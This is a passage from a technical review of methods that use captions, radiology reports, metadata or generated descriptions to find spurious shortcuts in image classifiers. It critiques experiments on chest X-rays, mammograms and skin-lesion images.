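Here $n_{11}$ is the number of captions that mention both features, $n_{00}$ the number that mention neither, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that mention only one. The terms under the root are the total numbers of captions that do and do not mention each feature. A value near zero means the features occur together about as often as they would by chance. A person then decides which correlations are spurious, since some, such as "teeth" and "smile", are harmless.

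CSBD found links in COCO between cats and couches, dogs and frisbees, and televisions and chairs. These links affected classifiers. An ordinary network was 72.6% accurate on photographs with a chair but no television, while its average was 89.3% across the four combinations of chair and television being present or absent. After the researchers changed how often each kind of image appeared in training, accuracy on the worst-performing combination rose to 84.2%.

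Both features come from captions, so leaving out either one weakens the measured correlation. Suppose two objects each appear in 10% of images and appear together in 5%, so φ is 0.44. If the captioner mentions each object half the time, independently of the other, both appear in only 1.25% of captions and φ falls to 0.21. A short caption that mentions one object may also have less room for the other, which would lower φ further.

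Zhang, Fryer and colleagues checked how much such errors matter by comparing 20 features derived from COCO captions with the dataset's object labels. The correlation between captions and labels was 0.545 for the presence of a feature (95% confidence interval 0.153 to 0.937) and 0.781 for the strength of the links between features (0.417 to 1.0). They conclude that errors in individual captions partly average out across a dataset, which fits SPELUNKA's formula. But the two intervals overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether the second correlation is really higher. The test also covers only features that appear in the captions, so it doesn't measure how many features the captions leave out.

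The researchers acknowledge that CSBD can discover biases only in features that the captions mention, and their experiments on faces show this. One set of captions for CelebA covered just five attributes (bangs, eyeglasses, beard, smile and age), and CSBD found few correlations with it. When the researchers had a LLaVA model describe the same images, CSBD also found a link between receding hairlines and grey hair, which the first captions could not have revealed. An ordinary classifier recognised more than 99% of receding hairlines on people with grey hair but only 18.6% on people with darker hair. CSBD raised the lower figure to 33.7%.

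### Reports and metadata as the text

In hospitals, radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each image can take the place of captions. Liu and colleagues, who extended Domino's mixture model to these sources, tested which of them helps to find which kind of failure. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large collection of chest X-rays with reports, and turned the metadata into short texts so that a medical relative of CLIP could convert everything into vectors. They then planted three faults in classifiers:

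- **Correlation.** A pneumothorax classifier saw supporting devices, such as tubes, mostly in patients *without* the disease, the reverse of the usual hospital pattern.
- **Rare slice.** A classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few side views of patients with the condition. They made up 2% of its positive training images.
- **Noisy labels.** A classifier that detects any abnormal finding had wrong labels for 30% of its positive frontal views.

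Liu and colleagues ran 100 bootstrap iterations for each fault. In each iteration, they drew a new sample of 1,000 training images and 300 test images from the collection and trained a network from scratch. They kept the share of affected images in the test set at 20% and accepted a network only if its accuracy differed by at least 10 percentage points between images with and without the attribute. The method returned up to five slices per run, and the table gives the mean Precision@10 of the best slice. The baseline, which uses no clustering, is the share of all misclassified images that have the attribute.

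| Input | Correlation | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Reports | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Images and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

On the rare slice, it helped a lot that someone had recorded the relevant attribute. The metadata states whether an X-ray is a frontal or a side view, and metadata alone scored 0.909, compared with 0.621 for images. Adding images and reports to the metadata lowered the score to 0.742, presumably because all three sources had equal weight even though images and reports were less relevant.

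For supporting devices, reports scored 0.578, hardly any better than images at 0.567. Radiologists often mention tubes, but a report's vector also has to represent everything else the report discusses. The best result, 0.638, came from combining images and metadata. Even if the metadata doesn't record devices, it may contain indirect clues, because very ill patients are more likely to have tubes and also to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine.

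The results with noisy labels show that recording an attribute is not always enough. The metadata again included the view, but metadata alone scored only 0.364, and more than half of its runs produced no valid slice. Only three of the seven input combinations that Liu and colleagues tried beat the baseline. They explain that wrong labels caused errors in both classes, so misclassified images without any finding outnumbered the affected images and the clusters became unstable. Raising the share of affected images in the test set from 20% to 30% improved the results for every input. In a single further run, clustering only the misclassified images within each class more than doubled precision for every input except metadata alone.

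Liu and colleagues describe a slice by comparing how prominent each word is in the texts of the misclassified images and in those of correctly classified images from the same class. This is close to the difference that SPELUNKA measures, except that the text comes from a radiologist or a scanner instead of a captioner. The words included "tube" and "line" for the correlation and "lateral" for the rare slice, all of which name the planted attribute directly. For the noisy labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". This word identifies the right images because portable machines take frontal views, but only a reader who knows that would recognise the attribute.

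## What goes wrong where images come with little or no text?

A general captioner can describe almost any everyday photograph, but specialised images can lack text in three ways. There may be no published text about them, no captioner that understands them, or no joint image-text embedding trained on them. Each shortage affects a different step of a discovery method:

| What is missing | Effect on B2T | Effect on LADDER |
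|---|---|---|
| Published text | None, because B2T generates its own captions | No sentences to retrieve |
| A suitable captioner | Misleading or useless keywords | No replacement for missing sentences |
| A suitable embedding | Unreliable scores and group labels | Wrong sentences retrieved, images sorted badly |

An unsuitable embedding is the hardest of these problems to notice. An absurd caption is easy to spot, but an embedding model gives a similarity score for every pair of image and sentence, and a score of 0.25 looks the same whether or not the model was trained on X-rays.

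### A general captioner on X-rays and satellite images

Kim and colleagues tried B2T's captioner, ClipCap, on the NIH chest X-rays and on FMoW satellite images. Its captions included "broken nose" for chest images and "city from the air" for aerial views. They conclude that B2T needs a specially trained captioner in such fields because ClipCap and CLIP learned mostly from natural images. They give example captions but no keywords or scores, so the test doesn't show what B2T would have returned, and it doesn't identify a shortcut in the satellite classifier.

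The caption "broken nose" is false, while "city from the air" may be true but fits many aerial images. If a captioner uses a phrase for 90% of the images with some attribute and 90% of those without it, then α and β are equal and the phrase doesn't help distinguish the two groups. A false phrase can be more useful if the captioner uses it mostly for images with the attribute. There is no evidence that ClipCap wrote "broken nose" mostly for X-rays with tubes, but if it did, the phrase would lead a user to the right images, much as "window" led to the frosted photographs.

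### Borrowing another hospital's reports

The NIH did not release the reports from which it derived its X-ray labels, so Ghosh and colleagues used LADDER to search reports from a different hospital, in the public MIMIC-CXR collection.

This can work because LADDER compares sentences with Δ, the difference between the classifier's successes and failures, rather than with particular images, so a sentence about a chest tube can rank high no matter which patient it describes.

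Borrowed text can reveal a cue only if the cue also occurs at the other hospital, the radiologists there mention it, and the embedding links their words to its appearance. Chest tubes meet all three conditions, and the embedding had an advantage because its training data included MIMIC-CXR. A tag that one hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays would probably fail the first two, since radiologists elsewhere have no reason to write about it. Borrowed reports are therefore least useful for cues specific to one hospital, such as the markers the pneumonia detector relied on.

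The sentences that LADDER retrieved for pneumothorax also show how reports differ from captions. Several compare the X-ray with an earlier one, and one mentions the "placement of 2 thoracostomy tubes" (chest tubes). These follow-up reports on patients under treatment describe changes that no single image can show, so the LLM has to separate what is visible from what the radiologist knew.

### What radiologists leave out

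*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compares reports with image annotations for 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 239 cases, the report was classed as normal but the annotators had marked an abnormality. In 194 cases, the report was classed as abnormal but the annotators had marked no abnormality. Most disagreements arose because radiologists wrote only about what mattered for the immediate clinical question, leaving out unchanged findings, signs of age, and evidence of ongoing treatment such as devices, leads, staples and catheters.

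A classifier can use signs of treatment as a shortcut, as happened with chest tubes. Tubes are probably a favourable case for LADDER, because doctors often order an X-ray to check on the tube or the lung it is draining. A radiologist has less reason to mention old staples or heart monitor leads.

Reports on other kinds of scan also often omit findings. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) checks the reports of 500 brain scans against the images for 12 kinds of finding. The reports rarely led to a false positive label, but they missed many cases of some findings, including bleeding and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. This was usually because the report did not mention the finding, rather than because the radiologist had interpreted it differently. In the terms of the captioning model, β was close to zero while α varied widely. The same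 reports were accurate about whether a scan was normal or abnormal overall, so text can be reliable for diagnosis and still describe the image incompletely.

*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compares labels taken from knee scan reports with the output of a network that analyses the images. Both were scored against expert labels for 58 scans, using the area under the ROC curve. Averaged over all findings, the reports scored 0.892 and the network 0.896. The gap was wider for fluid in the joint (0.820 for the reports and 0.957 for the network) and for bruising (0.865 and 0.947). Reports often omit these findings, though the experts may also have used a different threshold. Reports also contradicted the experts on 3 of the 12 scans in which the experts saw a Baker's cyst, a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee, by stating that there was none.

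If a report doesn't mention a tube, readers can't tell whether the patient has one. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that radiologists often don't state negative findings, so there may be no tube, but there may also be one that seemed unimportant. According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), researchers who turn reports into labels typically count an unmentioned finding as absent, so some labels are wrong.

The ambiguity matters most for methods like Liu and colleagues', which compare how prominent words are in different sets of reports. It matters less for LADDER, which needs only a few sentences about a cue.

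### Mammogram sentences made from a list

For mammograms, the text corpus consists of generated sentences. In earlier work, some members of Ghosh's team wrote report templates with a radiologist and filled them with findings that annotators had labelled in the VinDr mammograms. The nine kinds of finding are masses, architectural distortion, calcification, asymmetry, breast density, suspicious lymph nodes, nipple retraction, skin retraction and skin thickening. Each template also has slots for details such as subtype, side, position and depth. A typical sentence is "there is calcification in the right breast at mid depth".

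The researchers justify the templates by pointing out that mammogram reports follow a standard format. That makes the sentences realistic, but they cover only the nine findings on a list, including calcification, the shortcut that LADDER was supposed to discover. The list omits implants, clips left after a biopsy and labels printed on the image.

LADDER could also give the wrong name to a cue outside the list, because it always keeps the 100 highest-scoring sentences, even if none fits well. Suppose a classifier relied on small metal markers stuck to the skin, which can look like bright spots, as calcification does. A sentence about markers might have a dot product of 0.6 with Δ, but the corpus has no such sentence. If sentences about calcification score 0.3 and those about masses 0.1, calcification ranks first and the LLM will probably name it as the bias. That name might pass LADDER's test,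 because the images least similar to "calcification" would tend to be those without markers, on which the classifier does worse.

LADDER's large gains on mammograms, in both slice discovery and worst-group accuracy, suggest that it can find the affected images and repair the classifier when its corpus covers the right attribute. They are much weaker evidence that it can discover an attribute nobody had in mind, since even a random choice of three of the nine findings would include calcification a third of the time.

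The templates also make it harder to judge what the LLM contributed. LADDER's hypotheses include subtypes of calcification, which Ghosh and colleagues present as evidence of the LLM's medical knowledge. But the templates have a slot for subtypes, so the LLM may have taken some of them from the sentences it was given.

### Ink, rulers and dark corners in skin images

Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device with its own light. The images often show things that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the ink surgeons use to mark a lesion before removing it and the rulers doctors place beside lesions to record their size. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) explains that a ruler can predict cancer because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Dermatoscopes also darken the corners of the image, and the shape of the dark ring varies with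 the device, so it can reveal which clinic took the picture. If some clinics see more cancer than others, a classifier can use the corners as a cue.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests how ink affects a commercial network approved for medical use in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink. In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network recognised, and specificity is the share of benign moles it cleared. The last column converts specificity into false alarms.

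| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| With ink, cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

Because the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the 41 additional false alarms. Cropping reduced false alarms to below their original number, which suggests that other parts of the background had also misled the network.

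The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so the network still ranked most marked melanomas above marked moles. But many marked moles exceeded the fixed threshold for an alarm. In a clinic where only some lesions carry ink, the network would score a marked mole as more dangerous than an identical unmarked one.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars (rulers) from six manufacturers, one type at a time, to images of the same number of moles and melanomas, and ran a commercial network on all the versions. Without a scale bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six types lowered it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the network classified every benign mole as a melanoma. None of the six types significantly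 changed sensitivity.

This result is a problem for any method that relies on words, even with complete captions. A captioner would probably call all six scale bars a "ruler", so the keyword would combine harmful types with harmless ones. If the six types were equally common and two had no effect, accuracy on images with the keyword "ruler" would understate the harm from the other four. A caption would have to describe the scale bar's colour, position or markings to separate the types, and writers have little reason to include those details.

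*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports an earlier finding that dark corners covering a large part of the image push a classifier towards a diagnosis of melanoma. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on data that linked coloured patches to benign lesions. The network came to rely partly on the patches, and misdiagnoses increased significantly when the researchers inserted them into images of malignant lesions.

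### When no single cue stands out

Knowing the common spurious cues isn't enough to tell what a particular classifier relies on. In the 12,563 clinical photographs that *Global Saliency* (2019) examines, ink appeared in 58% of melanomas and 48% of ordinary moles, but in 74% of basal cell carcinomas and 76% of actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage. A classifier trained on this collection would be more likely to link ink with these last two diagnoses than with melanoma. Even when a cue is known, its relationship with the labels has to be measured again for each collection.

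*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) annotated seven artefacts in two collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. No single artefact correlated strongly with malignancy. Yet Attia and Mukherjee cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. Something outside the lesion must therefore carry a good deal of information about the diagnosis.

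One possible explanation is that classifiers combine many weak cues. Suppose seven independent artefacts each appear in 55% of malignant images and 45% of benign ones. Each artefact alone multiplies the odds of malignancy by 55/45, or 1.22, but an image with all seven has its odds multiplied by 1.22⁷, or about 4. Captions would hardly reveal such weak cues. If a captioner mentions each artefact half the time it is present, the rate of mentions differs between malignant and benign images by only 5 percentage points per artefact. With 200 images of each kind, that is little more than one standard error.

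*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* suggests it is more likely that the real cues are difficult to find. In that case, even accurate captions of the seven artefacts would not help.

### What text comes with skin images?

Most public skin image collections have little text to search. Marini, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, describe them as mainly images with inconsistent metadata or category labels and no expressive text. Derm1M does pair about a million images with text, but its descriptions generally state the type of lesion without describing its appearance. Many of its images are also photographs, textbook figures or pictures from the internet rather than images taken through a dermatoscope. If the text only names diseases, LADDER can't use it to discover that a classifier relies on rulers in the images.

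Marini and colleagues tried to create better text for about 16,000 lesions. They either filled a fixed template with recorded facts about each lesion or had one of four AI models write a note without those facts. They trained a model on the images and notes, and tested it on 15 collections. When the model searched for notes that matched an image, training on the templates gave the best results in all 15. On HAM10000, a collection of pigmented lesions, the score was 0.774 with templates, compared with 0.445 to 0.705 with machine-written notes. The results were more mixed when the model classified lesions directly.

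The experiment shows why text that is good for diagnosis may be poor for discovering shortcuts. Templates contain only recorded facts about the lesion, so they avoid invented details but also omit ink or a ruler unless someone has recorded it. The mammogram templates are similarly limited to their nine findings. A free description might include the ruler, but it might also include things that aren't in the image.

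Dermatology is better supplied with embeddings than with text. *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* is a version of CLIP trained on 105,550 skin images with descriptions from the medical literature. Its developers report that it labels medical concepts about as well as models trained on expert annotations. Such an embedding could help a user find images containing ink, but the user would first need some other reason to suspect that the classifier relies on it.

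### What each field would need

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LADDER may not suit fields with little text. They suggest having instruction-tuned models write the descriptions, but add that mammography and dermatology lack robust models for this. For these fields they recommend LADDER's usual sentence retrieval, which they call highly adaptable. Their mammogram experiments support that claim only for attributes the corpus already covers, and they did not test skin images.

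Chest X-rays already have reports and a specialised embedding, but they lack text about things that radiologists consider irrelevant, such as old staples, monitor leads and hospital-specific markers. Mammography would benefit from real reports in place of templates, and from descriptions of implants, clips and printed labels. In dermatology, someone would have to describe the whole image, including the skin and objects around the lesion. Satellite images need a captioner whose descriptions distinguish one aerial view from another.

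This might take less writing than it seems, because LADDER doesn't need text paired with images. A specialist could add a few dozen sentences about ink, several kinds of ruler and dark corners to a corpus without captioning any images. With a suitable embedding, LADDER could then retrieve those sentences if the classifier relied on one of these cues. But they would cover only cues the specialist had thought of, so the corpus would again be a prepared list. Finding a cue that nobody suspects requires descriptions by a person or model that has looked at the images.

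## Can an instruction-tuned vision-language model write the missing text?

A model that processes the images could describe cues that reports don't mention and specialists didn't think to list. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with LADDER, replacing its text corpus with descriptions from instruction-tuned vision-language models. This worked for photographs, but the results for chest X-rays are contradictory. The method also describes only the images that the classifier gets right, a weakness that a better model wouldn't remove.

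### How the workaround changes LADDER

LADDER normally computes Δ, the difference between the classifier's average success and its average failure, and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that match Δ best. The workaround replaces these sentences with text generated from the images. For photographs, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 receives each correctly classified image with the prompt "Describe the image". For chest X-rays, two radiology models, CheXagent and RaDialog, write the reports. As before, the LLM then uses the text to propose hypotheses with test sentences.

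The later steps stay the same, so LADDER still needs a joint image-text embedding to test each hypothesis. The workaround helps fields that have such an embedding but no text. A field without a suitable embedding would also need another way to sort the images, such as asking the vision-language model about each attribute, as HiBug does with BLIP.

Retrieval also kept the LLM's input short. Ghosh and colleagues report that GPT-4o needed only 33,217 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) to produce hypotheses for all six datasets. If a model wrote 100 tokens about each of 1,000 correctly classified images, the input for a single class would be about three times as long. LLaVA would take about half an hour to write those descriptions at the speed Kim and colleagues measured. Both the input length and the time are manageable, but the LLM would have to find a pattern in a much longer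 and less selective text.

The rules for MIMIC-CXR restrict where its reports may be sent, so the researchers used approved cloud services for GPT-4o and Gemini and ran Llama on their own computers. Text generated from the public NIH images avoids this restriction because it contains no hospital reports.

### Conflicting results on chest X-rays

Ghosh and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2025. In it, they report that generated descriptions work about as well as captions on photographs but worse than real reports on chest X-rays. An earlier version of the paper favours the generated text on both. It gives these worst-group accuracies after repair, in per cent:

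| Source of the text | Waterbirds | NIH chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Captions or reports | 92.8 | 76.3 |
| LLaVA's descriptions | 93.5 | 78.4 |

The Waterbirds difference of 0.7 percentage points is too small to interpret, because the variation between runs is about 0.8. The worst-group accuracy of the ordinary, caption-based method on Waterbirds also differs between versions of the paper, and is 91.4%, 92.4% or 92.8% depending on the table.

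The Waterbirds comparison also doesn't test whether LADDER can work without generated text, because the "captions" came from BLIP, itself a captioning model. The experiment replaced BLIP with LLaVA and removed the retrieval step at the same time. If LLaVA's longer descriptions helped and the lack of retrieval hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The two versions reach different conclusions about the X-rays, and the models they name also differ. The final version uses CheXagent and RaDialog, whereas the earlier one names only LLaVA, a general model. A general model is unlikely to describe X-rays better than radiologists do, given that ClipCap's captions wrongly mentioned broken noses.

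A possible explanation is that GPT-4o already associates chest tubes with pneumothorax and might propose them after reading almost any text about the condition. LADDER would then repair the classifier even if the descriptions had contributed nothing. A control would be to give GPT-4o only the name of the task and count how many of the same hypotheses it returns. Without this control, worst-group accuracy after repair is weak evidence about the quality of the text.

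The final version's result is easier to explain because CheXagent and RaDialog learned to write reports from collections that include MIMIC-CXR, from which LADDER retrieves its real reports. The experiment therefore compares radiologists' sentences with a model's imitation of such sentences, which adds the model's errors to the radiologists' omissions.

### Why describing only the successes is not enough

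Finding a bias requires knowing what is more common among the correctly classified images than among the misclassified ones. A description of the correctly classified images alone shows only what is common in a class.

CelebA shows how large the difference can be. About 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women. Suppose one classifier recognises 87% of blond women and 87% of blond men, while another recognises 90% of the women but only 47.7% of the men, the worst-group accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The composition of their successes and failures would be:

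| | Equal accuracy | Biased against men |
|---|---|---|
| Women among correctly classified images | 94% | 97% |
| Men among misclassified images | 6% | 25% |

The successes look almost the same for both classifiers, so an LLM that read only the descriptions of the successes would probably propose "woman" as a bias in either case. The evidence of the bias is in the failures, where the share of men is four times as high.

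Rare cues, by contrast, may be overlooked. If ink appears in 15% of the melanomas that a classifier recognises and 2% of those it misses, comparing the two sets would show a sevenfold difference. But if the LLM is given only descriptions of the successes, most of them won't include ink, and it could easily focus on skin colour, hair or the shape of the lesion instead.

LADDER's later test can reject some false proposals. For example, it can split the blond images by their similarity to "woman" and discard the hypothesis if the error rate is the same in both groups. But it can't recover a cue that the LLM never proposed. Using LLaVA to write the text also loses the link that retrieval has to the classifier's features, because LLaVA describes whatever is in the picture, whether or not the classifier uses it.

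One benefit of dropping retrieval is that LLaVA writes its descriptions without reference to Δ, so a hypothesis based on them has no built-in advantage when it is tested. Passing the test is therefore somewhat better evidence for the hypothesis, although the same images still supply both the descriptions and the test.

The missing comparison would be easy to add. The same model could also describe the failures. The LLM could then compare both sets of descriptions, or a program could count which words differ between them, as SPELUNKA does. This would require little extra computation, because a classifier usually has fewer failures than successes.

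The prompt could also be more specific. "Describe the image" leaves the choice of details to the model, and Kamath and colleagues found that people, at least, mention far more negations and events when the instructions ask for them. But a question about rulers would find only rulers, so someone would again have to list the possible cues beforehand. A request to describe everything outside the lesion names no cue but still directs the description away from the diagnosis.

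### From the dataset's text to the model's training data

A vision-language model can describe images that have no text because it was trained on other images paired with text. Using one therefore moves the need for text from the dataset to the model's training data.

For chest X-rays, much of that training data is the same material. The models that write the descriptions were trained on MIMIC-CXR reports, and Ghosh and colleagues test the hypotheses with an embedding trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. If radiologists seldom mention old staples, the report-writing models have few examples of reports that mention them, and the embedding has few examples linking the word to how staples look. A hospital's tag in the corner of the image would be missing for the same reason. A general model might do better with tags, since it has learned to describe letters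 and labels in all kinds of pictures and hasn't been trained to ignore them in X-rays.

The researchers acknowledge part of this when they mention a trade-off between using radiology reports directly to identify bias and using them to build better image-text models. A hospital that has reports for its own images can search those reports directly, without a model. Using an image-text model trained elsewhere makes sense for a hospital that has only images.

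For photographs, the same kind of encoder appears twice. LLaVA-1.5 processes images with a CLIP encoder, and LADDER tests the hypotheses in a CLIP embedding. Their resolutions differ, however. LLaVA's encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, while the version of CLIP that LADDER uses divides one of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 32 pixels wide:

$$\left(\frac{336}{14}\right)^2 = 576 \text{ patches} \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{224}{32}\right)^2 = 49 \text{ patches}$$

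LLaVA could therefore describe something small, such as a ring on a bird's leg, that barely affects the vector used in the test. LADDER might then reject the right cue even though the LLM had named it. There is some evidence that patch size matters for spurious correlations. In controlled comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 percentage points.

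The same study shows how much performance depends on the training data. Worst-group accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of training images than with the number of parameters. The rank correlations were 0.57 and 0.48 on CelebA, and 0.41 and 0.05 on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7%, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone. That is probably too strong, because the two averages cover different model designs and DFNDR-2B was produced by more than filtering. When only the training data varied, though, models trained on larger and better-filtered collections also tended to do better.

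A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of robustness. Three of the models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet but very different worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars, in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, giant | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| SigLIP, SO400M | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| CLIP bigG, worldwide | 83.0 | 31.2 |

With two classes, 31.2% is worse than guessing. An embedding that confuses a car with its surroundings this much would also be a bad choice for deciding which images show which attribute. These figures come from using the models as classifiers, and further training can change how an encoder's output affects a written description. They are still a reason to check a model on images that break familiar associations before relying on its text.

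### Are there suitable models for specialised images?

Ghosh and colleagues did not try the workaround on mammograms or skin images because they lacked a robust model. The models they used date from 2023 and early 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, accepts an image with a written request and was trained on skin images as well as chest X-rays. GeoChat has done the same for satellite images since 2023. The existence of these models doesn't show that they are robust enough for discovering shortcuts. Developers usually score medical models on whether they give the right diagnosis or produce a report that agrees with a radiologist's. Mentioning a ruler doesn't raise either score, and correctly noting old staples could lower the report score if the radiologist left them out.

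The descriptions of skin images in Derm1M mostly just name the type of lesion, so a model trained on them has few examples of text about ink or dark corners and may describe these features poorly.

*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* already provides images with annotated artefacts, so a direct test would take little work. A researcher could have a model describe these images and count how often it omits each artefact when present and mentions it when absent. This would measure both captioning error rates on the kind of cues a classifier might wrongly rely on.

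Mammography is harder because LLaVA-1.5 works at too low an image resolution. The classifier in the LADDER experiments processes mammograms at 1,520 by 912 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 would shrink the longer side to 336 pixels, a factor of about 4.5, so a calcium deposit four pixels wide would become smaller than one pixel. Training on reports could not restore the lost detail. A suitable model needs to accept larger images or process them piece by piece.

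Text for training such a model exists, but it isn't public. Ghosh and colleagues searched a large corpus of in-house mammogram reports in an early version of LADDER, then replaced it with templated sentences in later versions. Institutions with similar archives could train a model to describe mammograms and share it without releasing the reports, if privacy rules permit. Its descriptions would still tend to omit what the radiologists left out of their reports.

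### Which errors create a false bias, and which hide a true one?

Generated descriptions contain invented details as well as omissions, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5, whose errors Ko and colleagues measured, is the version LADDER uses. How much harm an invented or missing detail does depends on whether the LLM reads about the successes only, as in the workaround, or about the failures as well:

| Error in the descriptions | Successes only | Successes and failures |
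|---|---|---|
| Inventing a detail equally often in all images | Can suggest a false bias | Cancels out on average |
| Inventing a detail that fits the setting | Can give a real cue the wrong name | Can give a real cue the wrong name |
| Reporting a cue whether or not it is present | Can suggest a false bias | Weakens or hides a true one |
| Leaving a cue out | Hides a true bias | Hides a true bias |

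Invented details that fit the setting are especially troublesome because the later test may confirm them. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 dogs photographed outdoors and 60 of 100 photographed indoors. No photograph contains a frisbee, but the describing model has learned that dogs on lawns often come with one, and it mentions frisbees in its descriptions of 30 outdoor pictures. The LLM then proposes that the classifier relies on frisbees. In the embedding, "a dog with a frisbee" is closer to pictures of lawns than of living rooms, so the images that seem to lack a frisbee are the indoor ones. Their error rate is 40%, compared with 25% for the whole class, so LADDER accepts the hypothesis.

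Retraining with that hypothesis would probably still help, because it would balance lawns against living rooms even though the hypothesis names the wrong feature. But the wrong name would mislead anyone who acted on it. For instance, collecting photographs of frisbees would not help the classifier recognize dogs on sofas.

LADDER's ImageNet results include a possible case. For the class "stethoscope", LADDER lists "Littmann branding" as a bias, after a well-known manufacturer. Accuracy was 95.2% on images that matched this hypothesis and 51.3% on the rest. For "medical settings", the figures were 93.3% and 51.3%, so the two hypotheses may have matched mostly the same images. The brand name could have come from legible logos, but a captioner or GPT-4o could also have supplied it because it is associated with stethoscopes. Someone would have to check the images for the logo, since the accuracies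 can't distinguish between these explanations.

A describing model can also share the classifier's shortcut. A model that learned mostly from pneumothorax patients with drains might mention a tube when it detects a collapsed lung, even if the image shows no tube. Suppose it mentions a tube in 95% of the images that show one and in 60% of the pneumothorax images that don't. If tubes appear in 90% of a classifier's successes and 40% of its failures, the describing model's reports would mention them in 91.5% and 74%. The true difference of 50 percentage points would shrink to 17.5. If the LLM reads only the reports on successes, most of them would mention tubes even for a classifier that ignored tubes, and the LLM would probably propose tubes as a shortcut.

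Social biases work in similar ways. Sarridis and colleagues cite earlier research showing that demographic biases in CLIP's embeddings carry over to the retrieval and generation systems that use them. In their own CelebA results, even the models trained on DFN-5B, the training collection with the best average, misclassified 13.8% of the worst group, which is typically blond men. For DFNDR-2B, the best collection on UrbanCars, the figure was 22.0%. If a describing model has a similar weakness, it will describe blond men as blond less often, and a classifier's errors on them will look like errors on men with brown hair, or like mistakes in the labels.

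Stereotypes in the descriptions can also replace one attribute with another. For example, a stethoscope classifier might do worse when a woman holds the instrument, while the describing model writes "doctor" for men in white coats and "nurse" for women in the same coats. The LLM would then identify a bias toward doctors rather than toward men. A model that wrote "person" every time would avoid the stereotype but would also remove all evidence of the gender bias from the text.

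Comparing descriptions from a second model can help catch invented details, since a detail that only one model mentions is suspect. This check is weaker when both models were trained on similar data, as CheXagent and RaDialog were, because they can make the same mistake or omit the same cue.

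## How can biases that no text mentions be found?

A cue that no caption mentions may still be detectable from other evidence. A hospital database may record it, the numbers inside the classifier may reflect it, or editing it may change the classifier's prediction. Several methods look for this evidence first and name the cue later, sometimes by having a person look at the images.

### Patient records and scanner headers

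Ghosh and colleagues also ran LADDER on the RSNA mammograms without any sentences. They gave the LLM recorded facts about each image, including the patient's age, the camera view, any implant, codes for the machine and the site, and fields from the DICOM header, which holds the technical settings that scanners store with an image. The LLM then proposed attributes that were consistently present among the correctly classified images. The researchers tested each proposal by comparing the classifier's accuracy across the recorded values. This required no embedding, so it avoided the errors that come with sorting images by similarity.

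Accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. It also differed by 10 points between two values of the photometric interpretation, a setting that determines whether low pixel values mean black or white. Radiologists have no reason to mention this setting in a report, and viewing software normally corrects for it. If the training data lacked that correction, the classifier would have received some mammograms with black and white reversed.

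Neither gap proves a shortcut. The classifier presumably did better on the older patients, since the LLM was looking for attributes of correctly classified cases. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, and dense tissue can hide a tumour, so their images may be harder to classify. The photometric setting could be a proxy for a particular machine or clinic. A simple program could compare accuracy across a dozen fields, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the LLM was needed. Like the metadata that Liu and colleagues used, these fields help only if someone recorded them.

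### Clustering medical images without text

*Slicing Through Bias* groups chest X-rays by the classifier's own features. The researchers add one small layer to the trained network, which reduces the features to 128 numbers while keeping what matters for the prediction. They then cluster the diseased and healthy images separately with a mixture model, and rank the clusters by the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

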